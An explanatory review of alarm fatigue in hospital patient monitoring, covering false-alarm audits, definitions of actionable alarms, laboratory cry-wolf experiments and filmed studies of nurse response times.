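Many alarms came from default limits that nobody had adjusted. The patient with persistent atrial fibrillation accounted for about 30,000, or 8% of all audible alarms in the five units that month. By comparison, the hospital expected to prevent a little over 4,000 alarms a month when it silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm in all its adult intensive care units after the study. Drew and colleagues suggest that when a reading stays just outside its limit, the monitor should offer to change the limit, so that a busy nurse doesn't have to remember to do it.

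Persistent atrial fibrillation causes needless alarms even when the heart rate limit is sensible, because the rhythm alarm keeps repeating. Staff need to know when the fibrillation starts, so they can slow the heart, and when it stops, because a clot may then travel to the brain. Alarms in between add nothing for a patient already under treatment.

Weak signals caused many of the false alarms for a stopped heart (asystole) or a pause in its beating. The five electrodes on a patient's chest and torso produce seven views, or leads, and a heartbeat that looks tiny in one lead may be large in another. The patient with 5,725 judged alarms had small beats in the six leads from the limb electrodes and normal ones in the chest lead. Software that checked every lead would have counted those beats. At least one lead showed heartbeats in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

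The minimum size at which a monitor counts a wave as a heartbeat is also a cut-off. Under an American standard, monitors should ignore any wave smaller than 0.15 millivolts. Without a minimum, software might count the small waves from the heart's upper chambers as beats after the lower chambers had stopped, and no alarm would sound. Manufacturers choose a higher minimum, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the beat to reach it in more than one lead. These choices make the monitor less likely to miss a stopped heart, but they also cause more false alarms for patients whose heartbeats produce small waves.

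The reviewers rated the signal as good for 75% of the judged alarms and as poor for only 9% of the false ones, so replacing electrodes to improve contact with the skin would have prevented few of these false alarms. Movement, such as toothbrushing, was a more common problem.

Pacemakers and conduction defects also cause false alarms. Rhythm software recognises beats that start in the heart's lower chambers by how wide they look on the trace. But beats also look wide in patients with a pacemaker that drives the lower chambers, or with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical pathways that delays the signal. If such a patient's heart rate rises above 100 beats a minute for a harmless reason, the trace can meet the monitor's definition of ventricular tachycardia. The San Francisco monitors had a pacemaker mode, but nurses had to switch it on, and it was on for only a third of the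 patients who needed it.

People also find some of these traces hard to classify. In *An annotated ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm database*, Pelter, Carey and colleagues (2023) used new software to search the records of 5,320 intensive care patients at the same hospital for VT. The software used all seven leads along with the oxygen and blood pressure signals. At least three experts reviewed each of the 22,325 episodes it found. They judged 54% true and 29% false, and could not settle the remaining 17%, most of which involved a pacemaker.

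In the 2013 data, 13% of the bedside monitors' ventricular tachycardia alarms were true, so the new software looks like a large improvement. The comparison is rough because the patients were different and nobody counted the episodes that the new software missed. According to the UCSF School of Nursing, Pelter's team is now comparing current monitors, AI and an updated version of the software, partly by using the records of 4,500 patients from 2024 and 2025.

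Brief spikes in a measurement also cause needless alarms. The cardiac unit's ST-segment alarms, for example, sounded about 200 times a day across 16 beds. Drew's group had earlier found that the most common cause of false ST alarms was a patient changing position in bed.

### Why estimates range from under 1% to 36%

Other audits give very different figures. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) searched for research published between 1980 and April 2015 and found 24 observational studies of alarms or of nurses' responses to them. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%.

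| Setting | Actionable alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | Under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Recovery room, adults and children | 17% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward | 1% |

Among adults, a smaller share of alarms needed action in intensive care than on wards, even though intensive care patients are sicker. This is probably because the studies counted different things. The 36% comes from a surgical ward where researchers studied only alarms for low oxygen. The lowest adult intensive care figure comes from San Francisco and is 0.3% of 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, according to Paine and colleagues. This appears to be the 12 long episodes divided by all the alarms of that type, true or false, and does not cover the other 2.5 million alarms.

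The share of alarms that need action also depends on the patients. An emergency department study in the review found that only 0.2% of 1,762 alarms were actionable, but it covered people with chest pain whom doctors already considered low-risk, so emergencies were very rare.

Paine and colleagues thought the quality of the studies was generally low. All but one covered only one hospital, and often one person alone decided which alarms were actionable. Only four of the 24 met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias, which included two independent reviewers and a clear definition of "actionable". In a 1986 study, the nurse looking after the patient recorded the alarms, counting 284 in about 2,258 patient-hours, or about one every eight hours. Monitors were simpler then, but a busy nurse may also have missed writing some alarms down.

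The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average. In their discussion, they put the share of nonactionable alarms at 74 to 99%, which leaves out the surgical ward, where it was 64%. The Joint Commission puts it at 85 to 99%, but at least six of the studies in the review found a share below 85%.

The San Francisco data show how much depends on the definition, because researchers have applied several to the same month of ventricular tachycardia alarms. In *Actionable Ventricular Tachycardia During In-Hospital ECG Monitoring*, Pelter, Suba and colleagues (2020) searched the patients' health records for what staff did after each true alarm. They called an alarm actionable if staff changed a drug, used a pacemaker, shocked the heart or ordered a laboratory test within 15 minutes. Like Drew and colleagues, they left out the patient with 300-odd episodes, but they counted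 slightly fewer true alarms among the remaining patients.

| Test applied to the alarms | Alarms that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm followed by treatment or a test within 15 minutes | 31 of 151 true alarms | 21% |
| True alarm lasting at least 10 seconds | 25 of 168 true alarms | 15% |
| Alarm was true | 502 of all 3,861 alarms | 13% |
| True alarm lasting at least 30 seconds | 12 of 168 true alarms | 7% |
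| True alarm lasting at least 30 seconds | 12 of all 3,861 alarms | 0.3% |

Someone could therefore quote anything from 0.3% to 21% for the same alarm in the same hospital. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A nurse who hears the alarm doesn't yet know whether it is true, so the shares of all 3,861 alarms are closer to the nurse's experience than the shares of true alarms.

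A definition based on what staff did misses any emergency they ignored, and it counts an alarm as actionable if they gave a drug that the patient didn't need. In this study the actionable episodes were at least clearly different from the rest, lasting 56 seconds on average compared with 4 seconds.

An international standard for medical alarms avoids part of this problem. As Klopfenstein and colleagues summarise it, an alarm is actionable if one would *expect* an intervention within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. But the Berlin team needed rules that a computer could apply, so it classified alarms by what staff had done. It did not count assessing the patient, repositioning a sensor or changing the alarm limits as interventions, and it left out diagnostic tests, which Pelter's team had included. If a nurse ran to the bed, examined the patient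 and decided to keep a close watch, the alarm would count as nonactionable, even though most people would be glad that it sounded.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits are larger than most older ones, but their figures vary just as much. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, analysed alarms from 49 premature babies in a newborn unit in Nairobi, Kenya. Each baby wore a pulse oximeter, a clip-on or wrap-around sensor that measures oxygen saturation and pulse. In 16,212 hours the devices produced 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The typical baby's oximeter produced nine audible alarms an hour, slightly more than the average of eight in San Francisco, even though it measures only two things.

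The researchers treat the short alarms as a sign that most needed no action, but nobody judged them individually. An alarm may also be short because a nurse answered it quickly, since rubbing a baby's back can restart its breathing within seconds. The oximeters also had a default delay of 15 seconds, so an alarm that sounded for ten seconds could mean that the baby's oxygen had been outside the limits for 25. The paper's totals for oxygen and pulse alarms add up to only about a fifth of the 565,413, and it does not account for the rest.

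The stronger finding from Nairobi is that about 44% of all oxygen readings were above the upper limit of 96%, while only 6% were below the lower limit of 85%. High saturation is dangerous for a premature baby on extra oxygen, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes, but reassuring in a baby breathing ordinary air. The study's protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who were not on oxygen, but staff did not consistently do so. The San Francisco patient's heart rate limit was also a default left on for a patient it did not suit.

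Technical alarms can make up most of an alarm count. They were 31% of alarms in San Francisco but 85% of the 396,011 alarms that *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports from three Swedish hospitals. In the Australian units described in *A descriptive investigation of alarm activation*, 89% of technical alarms were for disconnected electrode leads. An audit's result therefore depends heavily on whether it counts technical alarms as "nonactionable" or leaves them out. For this reason, *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, recommends reporting technical alarms separately. It also recommends that researchers publish the numerator, the denominator and the method of judging alarms behind any predictive value.

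Many published figures lack those details. *LIVES2025 The Silent ICU*, a report from a 2025 conference, gives a figure of 100 to 1,000 alarms per intensive care patient per day and states that 99.5% do not reflect "true urgent deterioration". That is a much stricter test than whether a nurse needed to act, and the report does not explain how it was applied. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, cites earlier studies in which 72 to 99% of alarms were nonactionable and more recent reviews that put the share at up to 94%.

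Computers may eventually classify far more alarms than people can. The Berlin team's database holds about 13.5 million alarm starts from intensive care, over a thousand times as many as the San Francisco reviewers judged by hand. Under the team's rules, a computer searches the patient's record for a relevant change in drugs within 15 minutes of an alarm, or an increase in breathing support within 30 minutes. The team has published the rules but not yet the overall share of alarms that were actionable.

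The results will depend on how carefully staff keep records. In Berlin, almost a quarter of the recorded changes to ventilators or their settings (53,875 of 230,711) were logged at times when the machine was supposedly on standby. Also, if a patient's monitor sounds every eight minutes, as in San Francisco, most drug changes will follow an alarm within 15 minutes, whether or not the alarm prompted them. The team tries to limit these chance matches by pairing each type of alarm with suitable drugs and excluding planned treatment, but some will probably remain, which would make the alarms look more useful than they were.

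## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

To find out whether false alarms make people slower to answer the next one, researchers have to change how often the alarms are true and keep everything else the same. They can't safely do this with real patients, so they do it in the laboratory, mostly with students.

In the usual experiment, each participant does a demanding main task on a computer, such as keeping a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick. Alarms go off from time to time, and dealing with them takes attention away from the main task. The experimenters set the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value) and measure how often, how fast and how accurately people respond. Many experimenters also pay participants for good performance on each task.

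### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates alarms of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed what psychologists call probability matching: they answered alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true they answered about a quarter. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

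People who can't tell true alarms from false ones do worse by matching their response rate to the share of true alarms than by always choosing the response that is right more often. Suppose that 25% of alarms are true and all mistakes are equally serious. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random quarter is right only when answering a true alarm (25% × 25%) or ignoring a false one (75% × 75%), which adds up to 62.5%. By the same arithmetic, if 75% of alarms are true, answering every one is better than matching.

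In a hospital, mistakes rarely cost the same. Answering every alarm is then the best policy as long as:

share of alarms that are true × harm from missing an emergency > cost of answering an alarm

In the earlier illustration, one alarm in twelve was real. A nurse should answer every alarm if missing an emergency is more than twelve times as bad as a wasted trip to the bedside. Missing an emergency is surely that much worse, unless the trip takes the nurse away from another patient in danger. A nurse who matched their response rate to the share of real alarms would answer only one in twelve, which would be far more dangerous on a ward than in an experiment where a mistake loses a few points.

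An average response rate can also look like matching when few people match. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light flagged a container as probably faulty, and participants had five seconds to send it back or let it pass. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters changed only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

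When participants had no way to check a container, the average response rate rose with the share of true alarms, much as matching would predict. But of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and three answered nearly all. Only the other 16 answered some and ignored others, and their response rates tended to exceed the share of true alarms. A hospital that looked only at its average response rate could overlook a few nurses who had stopped responding to an alarm altogether.

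These all-or-none responses were much more common than in the 1995 experiment. Whether participants could check the alarms may explain some of the difference. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own studies, in which at most 12% of participants responded this way when they could check whether an alarm was true, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

False alarms also affect how quickly people respond. Manzey and colleagues report that Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found participants mostly responded immediately when at least 39% of alarms were true, but clearly shifted to slow responses at 25%, the lowest share tested.

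### Checking before answering

Nurses can usually look at the patient before they act. To imitate this, Manzey and colleagues let a new group of participants inspect a heat image of the container, which was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do their arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when participants could check the alarms. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But they got less done on their main task. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with 75 for participants who could not check. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference.

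Once a third task was added, participants ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, participants still checked most of them. False alarms stopped people from responding only when the workload was also heavy. This may be the most relevant laboratory result for hospitals, where staff can check on a patient but are often busy. It also suggests that distrust of alarms and lack of time are not fully separate explanations for a nurse's late response, since the distrust may only show when time is short.

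### Do false alarms also damage trust in silence?

The engineer Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (not checking while it is silent). In theory the two could be independent, so that false alarms would reduce only compliance and missed events would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students in four groups of eight. The students steered with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. Three groups had an alarm and knew in advance what kind of mistakes, if any, it would make.

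| Alarm | Failures missed (of 40) | False alarms | Seconds to respond, all failures | Seconds to respond after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 32 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 0 | 32 | 1.91 | 1.69 |

After a true alarm, the students who had experienced false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Misses did not slow the response to true alarms. The false-alarm group, whose alarm was right 56% of the time, was also slower and less accurate than the students with no alarm.

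More surprisingly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, even though an alarm that never missed a failure gave students no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. The false-alarm group steered badly even before the alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 in the group whose alarm was prone to misses and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, whereas misses mainly damage reliance.

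Another possible explanation is that people in the false-alarm group may have glanced at the gauge beforehand because they expected an alarm within seconds. An alarm sounded in 72 of their 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility. They also suggested that frequent alarms are distracting, and that false alarms reduce trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses.

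In later work with Wiczorek and Guenzler, Meyer also found that the two responses are related. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue (target) or a green one (no target). The students learned after every image whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Green cues that were correct 90% of the time influenced the students' decisions when 95% of red cues were correct, but had no measurable influence when only 75% were. Making the green cues less accurate had no measurable effect on responses to red ones.

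Other experiments suggest the opposite. Manzey and colleagues found that when at least 86% of green lights were correct, participants who could not check left nearly all the green-lit containers alone, even if 90% of the red lights were wrong. This is a weak test, because the green lights became more accurate as the red ones became less so. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots an alert for approaching aircraft. The 12 pilots whose alert had more false alarms and fewer misses steered better than the 12 whose alert made both mistakes equally often. But about 70% of the alerts were true, so the pilots had less reason to distrust the system than the students in the Dixon experiment.

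Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, studied responses to warnings without the distraction of a second task. They gave 207 people $25 each and told them that the computer would draw a ball. A black ball would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Before deciding whether to pay, participants received either a warning or an all-clear, and they knew how often each kind of signal was wrong.

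After an all-clear, 5% of people bought protection if the system was perfect, and 28% did if it gave false warnings but never missed a black ball, although the all-clear still guaranteed that they were safe. Misses had no such effect on how people responded to warnings. When a warning was certain to be right, 83% bought protection if the system was perfect and 86% if it sometimes missed a black ball. Dixon and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but neither distraction nor glancing ahead can explain it here. A general loss of trust after false alarms seems the most likely explanation, at least for some people. On a ward, it might lead nurses to check on quiet patients more often, which could be good for those patients but would take time.

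### Which errors people pay to avoid

Ugarov and colleagues mainly wanted to know what people would pay for warnings of different quality. In their game, a buyer who cares only about average winnings should judge the two kinds of error by how common black balls are:

| Chance of a black ball | Loss in value per extra percentage point of false warnings | Loss in value per extra percentage point of misses |
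|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 25% | 3.75 cents | 3.75 cents |
| 50% | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents |

The rate of false warnings matters more when black balls are rare, because more draws are safe and can set off a false warning. But participants reduced their offers by similar amounts for both kinds of error, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10 or 20%, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for systems whose only errors were false warnings.

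Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including attitudes to risk and mistakes in calculating probabilities, but none fully fitted the results. They think many people don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. When asked how they had decided whether to buy protection, 70 of 206 participants mentioned only the presence or proportion of unreliable signals.

If hospital staff think the same way as the participants when they choose alarm settings, they will underestimate the harm false alarms do, because far fewer than one check in ten finds an emergency. However, the experiment did not involve clinicians, who may judge that harm better because they have worked around the alarms.

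### Urgency, graded warnings and stated probabilities

The 1995 experiment varied how urgent the alarms seemed by combining green, yellow and red lights with cockpit sounds of low, medium and high urgency. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same 138 students, Bliss (1993) reports that urgency had a significant but modest effect on how often, how fast and how accurately they responded. A more insistent sound is therefore unlikely to make up for many false alarms.

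A graded warning distinguishes a probable danger from a possible one. Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alert with one that also had an amber "maybe" level for aircraft that would pass at about the minimum safe distance. They found no general benefit, although they had expected pilots to save their attention for the serious alerts. Pilots whose alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses steered slightly worse with the extra level. The evidence is mixed, because Wickens and Colcombe also cite earlier experiments in which graded alarms improved people's responses to the alarms themselves. An extra level probably helps more when people have enough time to think about what it means and no other information.

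Giving the probability as a number has worked better. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), students managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money a night, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $5,000 if it froze. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a cut-off, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40% for different students. The best cut-off was 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $5,000 costs the same on average as salting. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) later published the experiment in a journal as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

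| Cut-off | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

The cry-wolf effect was moderate. Trust rose by less than half a point as false alarms became less common, and students followed the advice somewhat more closely at cut-offs of 20 and 30% than at 10%. At 40% they followed it less closely again, although their trust had not fallen. At that cut-off the computer advised against salting on nights with up to a 39% chance of ice, and many students presumably salted anyway. The effect may have been moderate partly because even the best version gave false advice more than half the time, so no group had a trustworthy system for comparison.

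Half of the students who received advice also saw the chance of freezing each night. Their decisions had an average expected cost of $1,002 a night, compared with $1,052 for those who saw only the advice. Changing the cut-off saved at most $44 a night, and higher cut-offs missed more freezes. Stating the probability therefore helped at least as much as reducing false alarms, without suppressing any warnings.

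In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played 100 rounds of a similar game for real money. In one version, protection was expensive, so the best policy without a forecast was to take the risk. When the forecast made protection worthwhile, students bought it 62% of the time if they saw only a recommendation, 88% if they saw only the probability, and 82% if they saw both. Each false alarm made students less likely to heed later forecasts that called for a change of plan, and the effect was stronger when they saw only recommendations. A student who knows that the chance of loss was 80% has less reason to feel misled when no loss occurs.

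Bolton and Katok also told some students exactly how the computer derived its recommendations from the odds and the costs, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace stating the probability each time. Similarly, a hospital might gain little from training staff in how its early-warning score works if the alert itself doesn't show the patient's risk.

### From the laboratory to the ward

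The biggest difference between these experiments and a hospital is the share of alarms that are true. It was at least 25% in the 1995 experiment, 56% in the false-alarm group of the Dixon experiment and about 70% for the student pilots. Manzey and colleagues tested shares as low as 10%, but Paine and colleagues' review of hospital audits includes a children's ward where only 1% of alarms were actionable. If responses keep declining as true alarms become rarer, most of these experiments understate the problem in hospitals.

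The difference in stakes would have the opposite effect. In the chemical plant experiment, participants lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, and ignoring unreliable alarms was often the best way to earn money. Nurses have much stronger reasons to answer. People facing real danger may also forgive false alarms. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would do so again. Only data from workplaces such as hospitals and air traffic control centres can show which of these differences matters more.

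Responding was also unrealistically easy, since participants only had to press a key or click a button. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how often people act on alarms that are usually true. The students knew only what the screen showed them about a container or an aircraft, whereas an experienced nurse may know that a particular patient's alarm goes off whenever the patient rolls over.

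Most sessions were short. Participants in the chemical plant experiment answered alarms for less than half an hour, and those in the two paid games played for about 45 minutes. Many also knew from the start how unreliable the alarm or forecast would be. They had little time to stop noticing the sound, so the experiments are evidence that people deliberately discount unreliable alarms. They can't show whether a nurse who has heard alarms for ten years stops noticing them.

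## Observation at work: do staff respond more slowly?

To test whether needless alarms slow hospital nurses down, researchers need to know how many such alarms a nurse has been exposed to and how long that nurse then takes to answer the next alarm. Monitor logs don't record response times, so a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put cameras in patients' rooms.

### Filming nurses in Philadelphia

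For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six small cameras per room covered the monitor's screen, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The team wanted to see how a large number of alarms affects nurses, so it first approached those whose patients had recently set off the most alarms, where it had that data.

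The researchers measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in. They measured it only for potentially critical alarms that started when no clinician was in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse busy with another patient could not tell from it whether a child had stopped breathing or kicked off a sensor.

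A total of 5,070 alarms sounded. For each potentially critical alarm, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child over the previous two hours. They sorted these counts into three groups and fitted a statistical model to the response times. They could use the first two hours of each session only to count earlier alarms, which left 647 alarms to analyse.

| | 0–29 earlier nonactionable alarms | 30–79 | 80 or more |
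|---|---|---|---|
| **Ward** | | | |
| Alarms in the group | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Modelled response time (minutes) | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Observed median | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Time by which nurses had answered 75% | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |
| **Intensive care** | | | |
| Alarms in the group | 70 | 122 | 27 |
| Modelled response time (minutes) | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Observed median | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
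| Time by which nurses had answered 75% | 8.0 | 17.8 | 28.4 |

People usually quote the modelled times, which doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In the observed ward times, however, nurses answered half of the alarms in the highest group within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the lowest group. The difference came from the slowest quarter, which went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. If nurses had simply come to distrust the monitor, the typical response would probably have slowed too. A few extremely late responses could also come from a nurse who was stuck in another room, or who had decided that one particular child's alarms could wait.

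Slow responses may also partly cause the higher number of earlier alarms. If a sensor slips while the nurse spends an hour with another child, the monitor may keep sounding until someone fixes it. Those alarms raise the count, and each also has a long response time because the nurse arrives late. The 58 ward alarms in the highest group probably came from very few children, since the researchers chose 80 as a level that only the top 5% of patients reached, so one or two such episodes could have had a large effect.

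Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses and patients to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was. They described their result only as consistent with alarm fatigue. Four of the 36 nurses said they answered faster because of the cameras, so ordinary response times may be longer than those recorded.

### A larger study finds no effect of recent alarms

The same team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one medical unit between July 2014 and November 2015. With 551 hours of video, it could estimate the effect of many factors at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one for every 11 hours of video. This time the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no measurable difference to the response time. Other things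 did:

| Factor | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse's workload | One patient: 3.5 | More than two patients: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Less than a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Earlier alarm from the child that needed action | Yes: 5.5 | No: 10.7 |
| Child under the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 | No: 11.1 |
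| Family in the room | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |

Nurses also responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

The larger study, from 2017, is the better guide to ward nurses because it could separate recent alarms from factors that tend to accompany them. For example, a nurse with three patients hears more alarms than a nurse with one, and also has less time to answer them. The 2015 study could not separate these effects. In the 2017 study, response times varied with staffing but not with recent alarms. However, that study did not include intensive care, where the 2015 study had found a steeper association between recent alarms and slower responses, so nobody has repeated the intensive care work with better controls.

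One factor in the table looks like the cry-wolf effect in reverse. Nurses answered about twice as fast when an earlier alarm from the same child had needed action. Bonafide and colleagues predicted this in 2015, reasoning that a nurse who has just rescued a patient will take that patient's next alarm more seriously. So nurses may well learn from a monitor's record, but mainly from the rare alarms that needed action. Another possible explanation is that a child who has already needed help is sicker than the others, and the nurse would have hurried anyway.

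### Rationing attention or chronic fatigue

The results of the larger study are consistent with nurses rationing their attention sensibly. There were 235 alarms for every one that needed action, and a nurse who responded immediately to each one would have neglected other children. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to guess how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Most of the factors in the table would make sense as such rules. A lethal-rhythm alarm is more worrying than a low oxygen reading, a child with complex needs is more fragile, and a parent at the bedside will call for help if something is badly wrong.

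The rules seem to have worked. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general, and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. This is the best evidence against treating every slow response as a failure. A hospital that judged its nurses by their average response time would mostly be measuring how quickly they responded to alarms that needed no action.

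These results call for caution. Fifty alarms is a small sample, and the average covers only those that began while the nurse was out of the room. A slow response can also make an alarm look nonactionable. Suppose a child's oxygen falls, and a nurse who arrived within a minute would have cleared the airway. If nobody comes for ten minutes and the child recovers unaided, the video shows no treatment. The team's 2015 definition partly addresses this by also counting alarms as actionable if they *should* have led to treatment, but a reviewer has to recognise those cases from the recording.

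The other reading is that the nurses had chronic alarm fatigue, which a two-hour window cannot detect. A nurse who has heard alarms for ten years may have stopped reacting long ago, in which case another 50 in an afternoon would make little difference. Supporters can point to the nurses in their first year, who responded twice as fast as the others, and to the slowing over the course of a shift. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) presented the study this way in its headline.

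The data don't fully support that headline. The researchers recorded years of experience, not how many alarms each nurse had heard in a career. New nurses may run to every alarm because they can't yet tell which ones matter, and people are tired by the end of a shift for many reasons besides alarms. Knowing how quickly the experienced nurses answered the *actionable* alarms would help to settle the question. They would be slow only for alarms that didn't matter if experience had made them better judges, but slower for both kinds if it had made them numb. With 50 actionable alarms and 38 nurses, the study was far too small for that comparison.

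### Surgical patients, premature babies and emergency departments

Paine and colleagues reviewed research up to April 2015 and found nine studies of how staff responded to alarms, but only two that compared response times with the number of alarms. One was the 2015 Philadelphia study. In the other, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) measured response times using the time stamps of a notification system for low-oxygen alarms in adults who had had orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for the rest.

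A difference of 12 to 15 seconds is small and barely reached statistical significance. More importantly, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found no association between exposure to false alarms and response time. The cry-wolf effect should depend on how often the alarm has been wrong. If only the total number of alarms matters, it is more likely that nurses respond slowly because they can't attend to every patient at once.

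In contrast, an older study of a cardiac care unit linked slower responses to a smaller share of valid alarms (Billinghurst and colleagues, 2003; also summarised by Paine and colleagues). But it also linked slower responses to sicker patients, who take up more of a nurse's time.

For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues observed a Dutch newborn intensive care unit where every baby had a private room. A camera on the monitor photographed the door every five seconds. Ten babies set off nearly 6,000 critical alarms in about 2,400 hours, and every alarm also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When an alarm went off with no nurse in the room, one entered within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

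That is less worrying given how briefly many of the alarms lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common type, ended within 10 seconds, although the monitor had already waited 10 seconds before sounding. When nurses did come within the 90 seconds, they typically took 56 seconds. So in most cases, the baby's oxygen had risen back above the limit before a nurse could have arrived. The nurses seem to have taken this into account, because the odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm continued. They were also more likely to answer an alarm for a slow heartbeat than one for low oxygen, and much less likely to answer one from a ventilator.

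The researchers did not test whether earlier alarms slowed the nurses, but their figures for individual babies allow a rough check. The right-hand column below is calculated from those figures and covers only alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room.

| Baby's condition | Critical alarms per hour | Answered within 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Late-onset sepsis (a blood infection) | 1.6 | 48% |
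| Necrotising enterocolitis (a severe bowel disease) | 1.3 | 41% |
| Pauses in breathing, common in premature babies | 5.4 | 28% |
| Chronic lung disease with pauses in breathing | 5.6 | 17% |
| Pauses in breathing | 0.6 | 10% |

The last baby had the worst response, but should have had the best if frequent alarms made nurses less responsive. Illness explains the pattern better. Joshi and colleagues found that nurses responded less to babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips and recovers, and more to babies with an acute illness. Differences between babies that the other measurements did not explain accounted for 30% of the variation in responses. Ten babies are too few to rule out an effect of alarm frequency, but the nurses clearly did not treat all alarms alike.

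*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* covered 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. It used no cameras and measured how long it took until someone confirmed an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe ones. These times are much shorter than in Philadelphia, but pressing a button on a monitor in a crowded department is easier than leaving one patient's room for another's, and it doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

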